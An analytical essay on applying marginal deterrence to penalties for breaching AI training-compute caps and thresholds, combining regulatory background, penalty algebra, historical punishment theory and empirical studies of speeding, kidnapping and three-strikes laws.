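# Marginal deterrence and graduated penalties for breaches of AI compute thresholds

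## Compute limits and what counts as breaking one

Marginal deterrence is the principle that penalties should rise with the seriousness of an offence. If a small breach and a large one carry the same penalty, someone who has already decided to break the rule has no legal reason to stop at the small one. The idea comes from the philosophy of punishment and the economics of crime. It now applies to artificial intelligence because governments have begun to regulate it by the amount of computation that goes into a model, which can differ between two models by a factor of a hundred or more. If a law set a single fine for training above a certain limit, a developer who used twice the limit would owe the same as one who used a hundred times the limit.

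### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

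FLOP, the total amount of compute, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 running at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips at full speed. Because a limit on training compute applies to the total, a slow cluster will also break it if it runs for long enough.

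Regulators use compute to identify models that could do serious harm before anyone builds them, because developers can estimate it in advance. Compute is linked to harm through scaling laws, the observed regularities by which a model's prediction errors shrink as its developer adds compute, data and parameters. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands or outside its developer's control, and more people will come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that a cloud provider can help check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so small firms mostly fall below the threshold. A developer who uses less compute to avoid a limit will generally end up with a weaker model, so the limit still roughly achieves the regulator's aim.

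Training compute is nevertheless an imperfect proxy for capability, and it has been getting worse. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, this gain is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match one that needed 4 × 10^25 a year and a half earlier, so a limit fixed in FLOP permits more capable models every year. Heim and Koessler report estimates that fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total compute. Newer "reasoning" models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which the training figure doesn't include. *Training Compute Thresholds*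 (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists this additional computation among the reasons the correlation between compute and capability has weakened.

Penalties are also hard to set because some abilities seem to arrive in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. If the jumps are real, a threefold breach of a compute limit might be hardly more dangerous than a twofold one, or much more dangerous. A FLOP count measures the size of a breach much more precisely than the danger it adds.

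### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A developer may lawfully cross it by meeting those duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose a systemic risk. According to Erben and colleagues' summary, the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order. State laws in California and New York now use the same figure, and so does S. 2938, a proposed federal law, according to the unofficial bill tracker Congress Docket.

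A compute cap is stricter. It is an amount that a developer may not exceed at all, or not without permission.

Most of the research on compute limits concerns thresholds, and its recommendations are hard to apply to caps. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, with tests of those models then determining which safeguards the law requires. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Under a cap, by contrast, the compute figure alone determines whether a training run is legal. The best argument for relying on compute alone is that nobody can test a model before it exists.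 Heim and Koessler leave some room for this by allowing precautionary measures based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary.

The clearest example of a cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until that department had its staff and its safety rules in place. After that, companies would need a government permit to develop such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also permanently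 ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so a violation of that ban could not be measured in FLOP.

The bill is not law. Both versions went to committee, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Its prospects have improved since the Democrats won the November elections, although *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) leaves open whether the party's more moderate members will support it. The Trump administration has also ruled out mandatory licensing before release. As of December 2026, no cap appears to be in force anywhere, though some less-watched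 jurisdiction may have one, so penalties for exceeding a cap are for now a question about possible future laws.

Lawmakers may also decide against compute caps. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he would prefer to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He gave no values for those thresholds. Such a rule would track danger more closely than a cap, but it would have no ready unit for measuring the size of a breach.

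Existing thresholds are well below the compute used in the largest recent training runs. As of September 2025, the highest estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute used to train published models, was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

| Limit | Line | What applies above it | Status, December 2026 | Grok 4 estimate as a multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
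| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties | In force | 50 |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 | Reporting duties | Revoked | 5 |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 | Duties | Enacted | 5 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | 10^25 | No training during the pause, then only with permission | Proposed | 50 |

Such figures are outsiders' estimates, because developers disclose little. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training. The Grok 4 figure is also more than a year old. Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If that pace held, the largest run of September 2026 would have used around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, though this is an extrapolation and doesn't describe a particular model. Even on the older figure, a hundredfold breach of a 10^25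 FLOP cap is realistic, since it would take only twice the compute of Grok 4.

### Three kinds of breach

Training above a cap is the only breach whose size is measured directly in FLOP. The overrun is the compute used divided by the compute allowed. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a run of 2 × 10^25 is a twofold overrun and a run of 10^27 is a hundredfold overrun.

The law has to state which computation it counts. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. The EU AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and Erben and colleagues would include all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, unless a rule excludes it. These choices affect who has to notify a regulator under a threshold, and can determine whether a developer has committed an offence under a cap, even when the compute is measured accurately.

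The measured size of a fine-tuning breach depends on whether the law counts a model's whole history or only the new computation. For example, during the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, a developer might take an existing model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tune it with a thousandth as much computation again. The bill would forbid this. Counting the model's whole history, the total is about 50 times the cap, but the new computation alone is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the cap. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with a similar problem by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new covered model.

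A developer can also break the law by neglecting the duties that a threshold triggers before or after a training run, even if the run itself is lawful. A larger breach could mean more duties neglected or a longer delay. A notification that arrives a week late is less serious than a risk assessment that nobody carries out. A larger breach could also mean that more was at stake. Skipping the evaluation of a 10^27 FLOP model is presumably worse than skipping it for a model just over the 10^25 line, so FLOP can still indirectly inform the penalty. But these measures can conflict. One company might file every document late for a fairly harmless model, while another omits one crucial safety test for a dangerous one. A legislator who wants penalties to rise with the size of the breach has to decide which is worse.

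The remaining breach is to misstate the compute used. The gap between the declared and true figures can be expressed in FLOP, but its size is a poor guide to how serious the breach is. Suppose one developer reports 2 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that used 4 × 10^26. Under the EU threshold this changes almost nothing, since both figures are far above the line. Another developer reports 9 × 10^24 for a run that used 1.2 × 10^25. That understatement is more than sixty times smaller, but it frees the model from every duty the threshold would have triggered. A better measure would be the obligations the developer escaped through the false figure, perhaps together with whether the developer lied or made a mistake. The extreme case is a run the developer never declares, which Erben and colleagues treat as a separate problem for verification.

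Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of thresholds, argues that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when it has a good chance of getting caught. This is plausible for a threshold, where telling the truth means some tests and paperwork, but less so for a cap, where it can mean losing the whole model. A developer that has already exceeded a cap has a strong reason to understate its compute, and may well skip the safety evaluations that would reveal the run, so a single project could involve all three breaches.

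### The expected penalty

How strongly a penalty discourages any of these breaches depends on its size and on the chance that the offender ever has to pay it. Economists combine the two in the expected penalty, the probability of being caught and sanctioned multiplied by the size of the sanction:

expected penalty = probability × sanction

A 1-in-10 chance of a $1,000 fine gives an expected penalty of $100. The probability here is the chance that an offence leads to a paid fine. If the authorities detect one offence in five and collect a fine in half of those cases, the chance is 1 in 10. An offender who cares only about average outcomes will commit a breach worth $150 but not one worth $80. That offender would consider a certain fine of $100 just as bad as the 1-in-10 chance of $1,000, but someone who dislikes risk would consider the 1-in-10 chance worse.

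Under a compute cap, the probability of a sanction and its size may both depend on the overrun, x. The expected penalty is then p(x) × F(x), where p(x) is the probability and F(x) is the size. If the law sets the same fine for every overrun, F(x) is constant, and a larger run carries a larger expected penalty only if the authorities are more likely to catch and punish it.

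## Marginal deterrence: why penalties must rise with the breach

Setting the same fine for every overrun, whatever its size, creates a problem that critics of harsh criminal law described centuries before economists named it.

### From the gallows to economics

In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), a traveller called Raphael criticises the English practice of hanging thieves. He argues that if theft and murder carry the same punishment, a robber has a reason to kill his victim, who is the witness best able to expose him. The murder adds nothing to the punishment and makes it less likely, so the expected penalty is smaller for the worse crime.

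In 1748 Montesquieu wrote that robbers in China never killed, because the law reserved its cruellest execution for those who did, while robbers in Russia always killed, because the law punished robbery and murder alike. He relied on travellers' accounts, and the "never" and "always" are hard to believe. His English example is more useful. Robbers there could hope to be sent to the colonies instead of hanged, but murderers could not, and he thought this kept highwaymen from killing. Even when two crimes carry the same sentence, a lower chance of suffering it for the lesser crime can still discourage offenders from committing the worse one.

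The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria stated the general principle in *Of Crimes and Punishments*. If two crimes harm society unequally but carry equal punishment, nothing deters people from the greater one when it offers a greater advantage. He wanted a scale of punishments to match the scale of crimes, but thought it enough for legislators to mark the main divisions and keep them in the right order.

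Jeremy Bentham turned the principle into rules. According to *The Rationale of Punishment*, a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. When someone could commit either of two offences, the punishment for the greater must be severe enough to make him prefer the lesser. Each part of the harm should also have its own deterrent. If a thief is punished no more for stealing ten shillings than for stealing five, Bentham reasoned, the theft of the other five goes unpunished. He also warned against punishments with a fixed maximum that the profit of the crime can exceed, a defect shared by compute fines with a fixed cap.

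The economist George Stigler apparently first used the term "marginal deterrence" in 1970, according to *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005). In that essay, *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974, a reprint), he asked why society doesn't punish every crime as harshly as possible, since harsher punishments seem always to deter more and often cost the state little extra. He answered that offenders choose between crimes, so one who already faces the harshest penalty for a small crime has no added reason to avoid a larger one. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he wrote, "he had just as well take $5,000." Gary Becker, whose 1968 article revived the economics of law enforcement, had instead limited punishment by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, but Stigler doubted that society values what a murderer or an arsonist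 gets out of his crime.

Stigler wrote that "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." A marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Under a flat fine, a developer pays for the first operation above a compute cap and nothing for the rest.

### The two conditions

Suppose a developer can choose any overrun x, where x = 1 means staying exactly at the cap. Let g(x) be the gain, meaning what the developer expects to earn beyond the proceeds of a lawful run, after paying for chips and electricity. The expected penalty is still p(x)F(x). A developer who cares only about average outcomes will choose the overrun with the largest net gain:

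net gain = g(x) − p(x)F(x)

Absolute deterrence requires every breach to lose money:

g(x) < p(x)F(x) for every x above 1

With an even chance of escape, Bentham noted, a crime worth £10 needs a punishment of £20 just to cancel the profit.

Marginal deterrence compares one breach with another. For a smaller overrun a and a larger overrun b, it requires

p(b)F(b) − p(a)F(a) ≥ g(b) − g(a)

In other words, moving from the smaller breach to the larger must add at least as much to the expected penalty as it adds to the gain. If the two are equal, the developer is indifferent, so a firm preference for the smaller breach needs slightly more. When x varies smoothly, the condition becomes

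p′(x)F(x) + p(x)F′(x) ≥ g′(x)

where the dash means the rate of increase. On the left, p′(x)F(x) comes from a rising chance of a sanction and p(x)F′(x) from a rising fine. If both are zero, any additional gain makes the larger breach the better choice. Disliking risk doesn't change this. Stigler showed that with a fixed probability and a fixed fine, a larger gain always raises the offender's expected utility.

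This standard is demanding because it requires deterring every enlargement of a breach. A penalty that rises more slowly than the gain still provides some marginal deterrence, and may be enough for developers who gain relatively little from more compute.

An invented example shows how one condition can be met without the other. An ordinary developer would gain $40 million from a twofold overrun, $100 million from a tenfold one and $200 million from a hundredfold one. A racing developer would gain $300 million more than the ordinary developer from each overrun, because any breach would put it ahead of a rival. The table gives the figures for the three overruns in that order, in millions of dollars.

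| Schedule | Expected penalties | Ordinary developer's net gains | Its choice | Racing developer's net gains | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and flat | 60, 60, 60 | −20, 40, 140 | Hundredfold | 280, 340, 440 | Hundredfold |
| High and flat | 250, 250, 250 | −210, −150, −50 | No breach | 90, 150, 250 | Hundredfold |
| Low and rising | 20, 90, 200 | 20, 10, 0 | Twofold | 320, 310, 300 | Twofold |
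| High and rising | 50, 120, 230 | −10, −20, −30 | No breach | 290, 280, 270 | Twofold |

The high flat schedule keeps the ordinary developer from breaking the cap at all (absolute deterrence) but provides no marginal deterrence. The low rising schedule provides only marginal deterrence, so the developer breaks the cap but stops at twofold. The low flat schedule is the worst of the four because it makes the twofold breach unprofitable but leaves the hundredfold breach very profitable.

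No schedule in the table keeps the racing developer within the cap, but both rising schedules limit it to a twofold overrun. The extra $300 million is the same for every breach, so it doesn't affect which breach the developer chooses. The high flat schedule keeps the ordinary developer within the cap but doesn't limit the racing developer's overrun.

Marginal deterrence can exist without absolute deterrence only if the expected penalty for the initial step over the cap is smaller than the gain from it. If both started at zero and the penalty always rose at least as fast as the gain, the gain could never exceed the penalty. Under the low rising schedule, the ordinary developer gains $40 million by breaching at all and expects to pay only $20 million. Anglo-Saxon law, which Bentham discusses, had a similar weakness. It set the penalty for killing a peasant at 200 shillings, a nobleman at six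 times that and the king at thirty-six times. The penalties rose steeply, but Bentham thought they were in many cases trivial compared with what the killer stood to gain.

Regulators' mistakes also weaken marginal deterrence. Suppose the high rising schedule is in force, but regulators mistake a tenth of twofold overruns for hundredfold ones, and a tenth of hundredfold overruns for twofold ones. The expected penalties become $68 million and $212 million instead of $50 million and $230 million. The difference between them falls from $180 million to $144 million, which is less than the $160 million the developer gains by choosing the larger run. A schedule therefore needs larger differences between penalties if regulators can only estimate compute roughly.

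Stigler's own condition is close to the one above. He imagined a criminal who commits S crimes a year, each worth Q if it succeeds, and faces a punishment F when caught. He required that

d(pSQ)/dQ ≤ d[(1 − p)SF]/dQ

Here p is the probability that the crime succeeds, so the chance of punishment is 1 − p, the reverse of the notation used for compute caps. The left side is the growth in expected takings as the crime gets larger, and the right side is the growth in expected punishment. As in the developer's case, a larger offence must not increase the net gain.

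Stigler's thief, however, keeps the money only if he gets away with it. A developer who is caught still keeps the model if the only penalty is a fine, so g(x) includes the model's full value. If the authorities delete the model whenever they catch the developer, the expected gain shrinks to (1 − p(x))V(x), where V(x) is the model's value. The developer loses more when the deleted model is worth more, so deletion provides some marginal deterrence even alongside a flat fine. But this isn't enough when detection is unlikely. A developer with a 1-in-5 chance of losing the model still keeps, on average, 80% of the value that a larger run adds.

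### Desert, past offences and higher fines

Many people would say that a bigger breach deserves a bigger penalty. This is retributive proportionality, which fits punishment to the offender's guilt. It often ranks penalties the same way as marginal deterrence, but for a different reason, and the rankings can differ. A developer who uses ten times the permitted compute through an honest accounting error may be less blameworthy than one who deliberately uses twice the permitted amount. Beccaria rejected intention as a measure of crimes and counted only the injury to society.

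Bentham discussed writers who thought a strong temptation should reduce the punishment because it reduces the fault. He accepted that they might be right about the fault, but replied that a punishment has to be feared more than the profit is desired, so a larger profit calls for a larger penalty.

Retribution also provides little guidance on how far apart penalties should be. Expected fines of $100 million for a twofold overrun and $101 million for a hundredfold one rank the breaches correctly. But if the larger run is worth another $160 million to the developer, the extra $1 million in expected fines won't deter it from choosing that run.

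Heavier penalties for repeat offenders serve a different purpose from penalties that rise with the size of the breach. Polinsky and Shavell explain that the prospect of a higher penalty next time adds to deterrence today, and that a record helps identify people who are likely to offend again. Stigler noted that a first-time offender may have broken the law almost by accident. These reasons apply whatever the size of the offence, so a law could triple the fine for a third breach and still charge the same for a twofold overrun as for a hundredfold one. A developer planning one enormous run would never face the higher rate. *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* extends an earlier model of repeat offending to show that raising penalties for both repetition and severity may produce an inconsistent enforcement policy.

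Raising all fines is no substitute for graduating them either. Adding $100 million to every fine makes breaches less attractive but leaves the differences between fines unchanged. Multiplying every fine by the same factor widens any existing differences but leaves a flat schedule flat. Stigler warned that doubling or halving an otherwise appropriate schedule distorts marginal deterrence.

When penalties have a ceiling, raising all of them can weaken the deterrent against larger breaches. Suppose the fines for three sizes of overrun are $100 million, $300 million and $900 million, with a ceiling of $1 billion. Doubling them gives $200 million, $600 million and $1 billion, so the gap between the two largest fines shrinks from $600 million to $400 million. Raising the original fines tenfold puts all three at the ceiling. Bentham observed that a legislator who attaches great punishments to small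 offences loses the power to impose greater ones for great offences.

### The argument applied to compute caps

The case for graduated penalties under a compute cap rests on five premises:

1. A developer that breaks a cap can choose how far to exceed it.
2. A larger run brings the developer a larger gain.
3. Beyond some overrun, the expected penalty stops rising.
4. Some developers will exceed the cap whatever penalty the law threatens.
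5. Larger overruns are more dangerous.

Once the expected penalty stops rising, using more compute increases the developer's gain but not the penalty. The developer will then keep adding compute until the chips, electricity or data for a larger run would cost more than the larger model would earn. If the fine and the chance of paying it are the same for every overrun, the expected penalty is flat from the moment a developer crosses the cap, so every developer in breach will expand its run to that point.

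A penalty that rises with the overrun but levels off, say at tenfold, would split developers into two groups. Some would stop below tenfold because the higher penalty for going further would outweigh the gain. Others would accept the maximum penalty and then go as far as they could afford. A developer in the second group that could afford a hundredfold overrun would have no reason to stop at twentyfold.

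Each of these premises is necessary. A developer that exceeds a cap by 5% because of a measurement error hasn't chosen the size of its breach, so a steeper penalty schedule would only encourage it to account for its compute more carefully. If larger models quickly stopped being more profitable, cost alone would keep overruns small. If the expected penalty kept pace with the gain, the problem would already be solved. And if a high flat fine could deter every developer, none would be choosing between a small breach and a large one.

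Developers might also prefer one large breach to several small ones. Stigler noted that the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is now the chance of detection for each offence. If each illegal training run has a 20% chance of detection, five runs carry a 67% chance of at least one conviction, while one large run carries a 20% chance. He concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to attempt rare, very large thefts. Several small models are not equivalent to one large one, but a developer that wants the most from a fixed risk of detection has a similar reason to put its compute into a single run.

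Among developers who will breach the cap "whatever the penalty", graduated penalties can only help with those who still care about paying more for a larger breach. The racing developer is one of them. No penalty in the table is large enough to keep it within the cap, but it still compares the penalties for different breaches. A rising schedule of fines wouldn't restrain a developer who believes that the authorities will never find the run, and so expects no penalty for any breach, or a government project that no court can fine. Both might train far above the cap, as the argument predicts.

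Nothing in the argument so far implies that larger overruns harm others more. If a hundredfold overrun were no more dangerous than a twofold one, a flat fine would let lawbreakers earn more without leaving the public worse off. The case for changing the law therefore depends on the premise that danger rises with compute. If it does, a flat penalty encourages developers who have already decided to breach the threshold to do so in the most harmful way. If dangerous abilities arrive in jumps, danger may rise over the whole range but stay level over parts of it, and increasing the penalty within those parts would achieve little.

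The size of the steps can also be based on danger. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter whose waste does $100 of harm per gallon. If the expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five, the polluter will dump more only when the benefit exceeds the additional harm. The regulator needs to know the harm but not the polluter's profit. This only partly helps with AI models, because a developer's profits are hard for outsiders to estimate, but the harm from an untested model may be even harder. Harm-based steps would also fail to deter a larger breach whenever the developer's gain exceeded the harm. A legislature that sets a cap has presumably decided that gains rarely exceed the harm. If it is right, steps that match the harm will usually exceed the gain too, and so satisfy the condition for marginal deterrence.

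Marginal deterrence may lead to more small breaches. Suppose the ordinary developer is typical and the largest expected penalty the law can impose is $165 million, less than the $200 million gain from a hundredfold run. The developer gains another $100 million by moving from tenfold to hundredfold, so to deter that move, the tenfold penalty can be no more than $65 million. It gains another $60 million by moving from twofold to tenfold, so the twofold penalty can be no more than $5 million. With a penalty that low, many developers whom a flat $165 million penalty would have kept within the cap might use twice the compute it allows.

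Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless conclude that the penalty for the lesser offence should be lower than it would ideally be if the greater offence weren't an option. At that ideal level, the people only just tempted to commit the lesser offence gain about as much as the harm they do, so society loses very little if a slightly lower penalty leads them to commit it. The lower penalty also leads some people to switch to the lesser offence from the greater one, which did more harm than they gained from it. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied offenders who choose the level of an activity, which is closer to choosing how far to exceed a compute threshold. They also found that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

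Polinsky and Shavell count the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which Stigler refused to do for most crimes. An illegally trained model might have paying customers and useful applications, so its benefits are harder to dismiss than an arsonist's. But a legislator who regards the cap as absolute may ignore them. The decision then depends on how much harm each breach does and how many developers change their behaviour. If a hundredfold run does fifty times the harm of a twofold run, persuading one developer to move from the larger to the smaller would offset up to 49 new twofold breaches. If it does only twice the harm, one new twofold breach would cancel the benefit.

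## Do offenders respond to graduated penalties?

The case for graduated penalties depends on whether someone who has already decided to break a rule still considers the heavier penalty for a worse breach. Economists have looked for this behaviour in drivers, kidnappers and repeat offenders. The best evidence comes from speeding, and even there the response is modest.

Legislatures and courts behave as if offenders respond to graduated penalties. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019), in *Marginal deterrence at work*, examined a 2004 survey of US prison inmates whose crimes went back as far as 1953. The average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times as long as the one for attempted trespass. Sentences rose with the seriousness of the crime in Oregon, where the increase was steepest, 23 times more steeply than in Minnesota, where it was flattest. By the most conservative estimate, sentences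 for the same type of crime were 19% longer in states with the death penalty. That fits Mookherjee and Png's model, in which a state with a higher maximum penalty can punish lesser crimes more and still keep a gap between those penalties and the ones for the worst crimes.

None of this shows that graded sentences change what offenders do. Crinò and colleagues explicitly leave aside the causes of crime, and they don't claim that the death penalty causes the longer sentences. States that execute murderers may be harsher on everyone, and a belief that murderers deserve more punishment would produce a rising scale even if nobody was trying to deter crime. In one suggestive comparison, states with high crime rates in the late 1990s went on to punish the most serious crimes more harshly than other states did, and the least serious more leniently, and their violent crime fell faster. But crime may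 fall fastest wherever it is unusually high, regardless of sentencing.

### Speeding under stepped fines

Speeding resembles a compute overrun more closely than most crimes do, because the law measures the breach on a continuous scale and the driver chooses how far to exceed the limit. In Germany the fine rises in steps. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, studied about 155,000 speeding tickets from stretches of motorway with a limit of 100 km/h, issued in 2005–06 and from January 2009 to March 2010. They also used 290,000 measurements from single-lane roads, where the equipment monitored traffic but nobody got a ticket.

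If drivers respond to the steps, unusually many should travel at or just below the speed where the next fine begins. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the speeds around each step to estimate how many drivers would travel there anyway, then counted the excess. The table gives the penalties and results. The researchers measured the excess for the two lowest brackets on the single-lane roads and the rest on the motorway.

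| Speed above limit (km/h) | Fine before February 2009 | Fine afterwards | Driving ban | Excess of drivers at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | €10 | €10 | None | 5%, could be chance |
| 10–15 | €20 | €20 | None | 17% |
| 15–20 | €30 | €30 | None | Positive but imprecise |
| 20–25 | €63.50 | €93.50 | None | 36% |
| 25–30 | €73.50 | €103.50 | 1 month for a second offence within a year | 42% |
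| 30–40 | €98.50 | €143.50 | 1 month for a second offence within a year | None |
| 40–50 | €123.50 | €183.50 | 1 month | None |
| 50–60 | €173.50 | €263.50 | 1 month | None |

The excesses of 36% and 42% held up when the researchers fitted the curve in other ways. Marginal deterrence therefore works on some drivers, who break the limit but consider the penalty when deciding how far to exceed it.

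Drivers responded more clearly at 25 km/h over the limit, where the fine rose by just €10, than at 20 km/h over, where it more than doubled even before 2009. This suggests that money wasn't all that mattered to them. Drivers who crossed the 25 km/h line also collected more penalty points and risked a ban if police caught them again within the year, which may have worried them more than the fine. Yet there was no excess at 40 km/h, where even a first offence starts to bring a one-month ban. Traxler and colleagues suggest that the fastest drivers either value speed very highly or think the police are unlikely to catch them.

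The argument about flat penalties also applies on a small scale in their model. Because the fine is constant between two steps, a driver who doesn't stop at a step will go exactly as fast as if there were no fine. The model predicts nearly empty ranges of speed just above each step, where slowing down by one or two km/h would save the driver money. The researchers found no such gaps. Some drivers probably ended up in these ranges by mistake, since a speedometer may legally overstate a car's speed by up to 13% and only about a third of surveyed drivers knew exactly how much the police deduct from a reading. Others may have expected no ticket.

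In February 2009 Germany raised the fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit by roughly half. The share of all measured vehicles above that speed fell by about a quarter, from 3.0% to 2.3%. A comparison that matched speed checks by time, weather and road conditions gave a similar result. But there was no comparison group of roads where the fines stayed the same, so the recession or other changes between the two periods could have contributed. The drop also doesn't show how many drivers began to obey the limit and how many still broke it by a smaller margin.

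Drivers also responded to the risk of a check. The share of vehicles travelling more than 20 km/h over the limit was 1.41% where and when checks were least predictable, compared with 1.09% where and when they were most predictable.

### Crimes that conceal other crimes

*Evidence of Marginal Deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) comes close to testing More's argument about the robber who kills his victim, using data on Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012. Deaths in kidnappings became more common when Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which brought it closer to the penalty for murder. The trend reversed after Italy introduced heavier penalties for murder.

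The reversal is the most persuasive part, because if the rise in violence had only coincided with the tougher kidnapping law, it would have taken a second coincidence for it to end when the murder penalty went up. Still, the result depends on a handful of legal changes in one country, and police methods or the gangs may have changed at the same time. The result may not cover the whole country, since *A Note on Marginal Deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2013), an earlier version with an almost identical summary, described the kidnappings as Sardinian.

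Between 1993 and 1995, 24 US states passed "three strikes" laws. Most of these laws impose a life sentence for a third serious violent crime, with no release for at least 25 years. The average sentence for people entering prison for murder in 1992 was 23.5 years. A robber with two earlier convictions could therefore expect about the same punishment whether or not he killed the witness.

Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared homicide rates across all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, allowing for lasting differences between states. The laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. Few robbers would need to become killers to produce such a large increase. There were about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes, so if one violent crime in a thousand turned into a murder because of the law,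 homicides would rise by about 17%.

Killing a witness is also risky. Police solved 66% of murders in 1997 but only 26% of reported robberies, so the expected penalty for murder could be higher even if both crimes carried the same sentence. Marvell and Moody accept that killing would make sense to an offender only in rare situations.

The main weakness of Marvell and Moody's study is that most states hardly used these laws. *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) cites figures showing that by 2000 California had sentenced more than 40,000 people under its law, while no other state had reached 1,000. If the laws caused the increase in homicides, it should be largest where courts applied them most. Yet Marvell and Moody found more homicides in almost all 24 states, and they mostly failed to link the size of the increase to differences between the laws. They reply that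 criminals may fear a law that prosecutors never use, and they checked for existing trends in homicide and crime that might explain the result. Even so, because the increase barely depends on the law's content, some other difference between states with and without these laws seems a more likely cause. *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy*, which used data from 188 large cities, reports a short-term increase of 13–14%, but it covers the same laws, so it doesn't settle whether they caused the increase.

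Iyengar studied California's three-strikes law using the records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego from 1990 to 1999. She compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, on the assumption that the order determined how many strikes they had. Among those facing a third strike, the law appeared to cut reoffending by 28%. But those who did reoffend were 9 or 10 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime. Robbery made up a larger share of the new crimes, while burglary and theft made up a smaller share.

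If this were right, it would show a flat penalty providing absolute deterrence but weakening marginal deterrence, as the high flat fine does for the ordinary and racing developers. But a law that mainly deters thieves will raise the violent share of the remaining crimes even if nobody switches from theft to violence. Iyengar admits that the data can't fully separate these two explanations, and attributes about three-quarters of the fall in crime to non-violent offenders.

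The other problem is more serious. Open Philanthropy's *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a research review by a US grant-making organisation, argues that the study misreads the law. Iyengar assumed that any felony counted as a strike if it came after a serious crime. A burglary followed by a theft therefore made two strikes, while a theft followed by a burglary made one. But only serious or violent felonies count, so both offenders would have one strike. They faced the same sentence for their next crime, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a harsher sentence.

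The two three-strikes studies also reached different results on murder. Marvell and Moody found that murders increased, and concluded that the laws had removed offenders' reason to spare witnesses. Iyengar found that murder made up a smaller share of new crime, and attributed this to the death penalty, which still made the punishment for murder harsher than for other crimes. Marginal deterrence can explain both results, so neither gives it much support.

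### Null results

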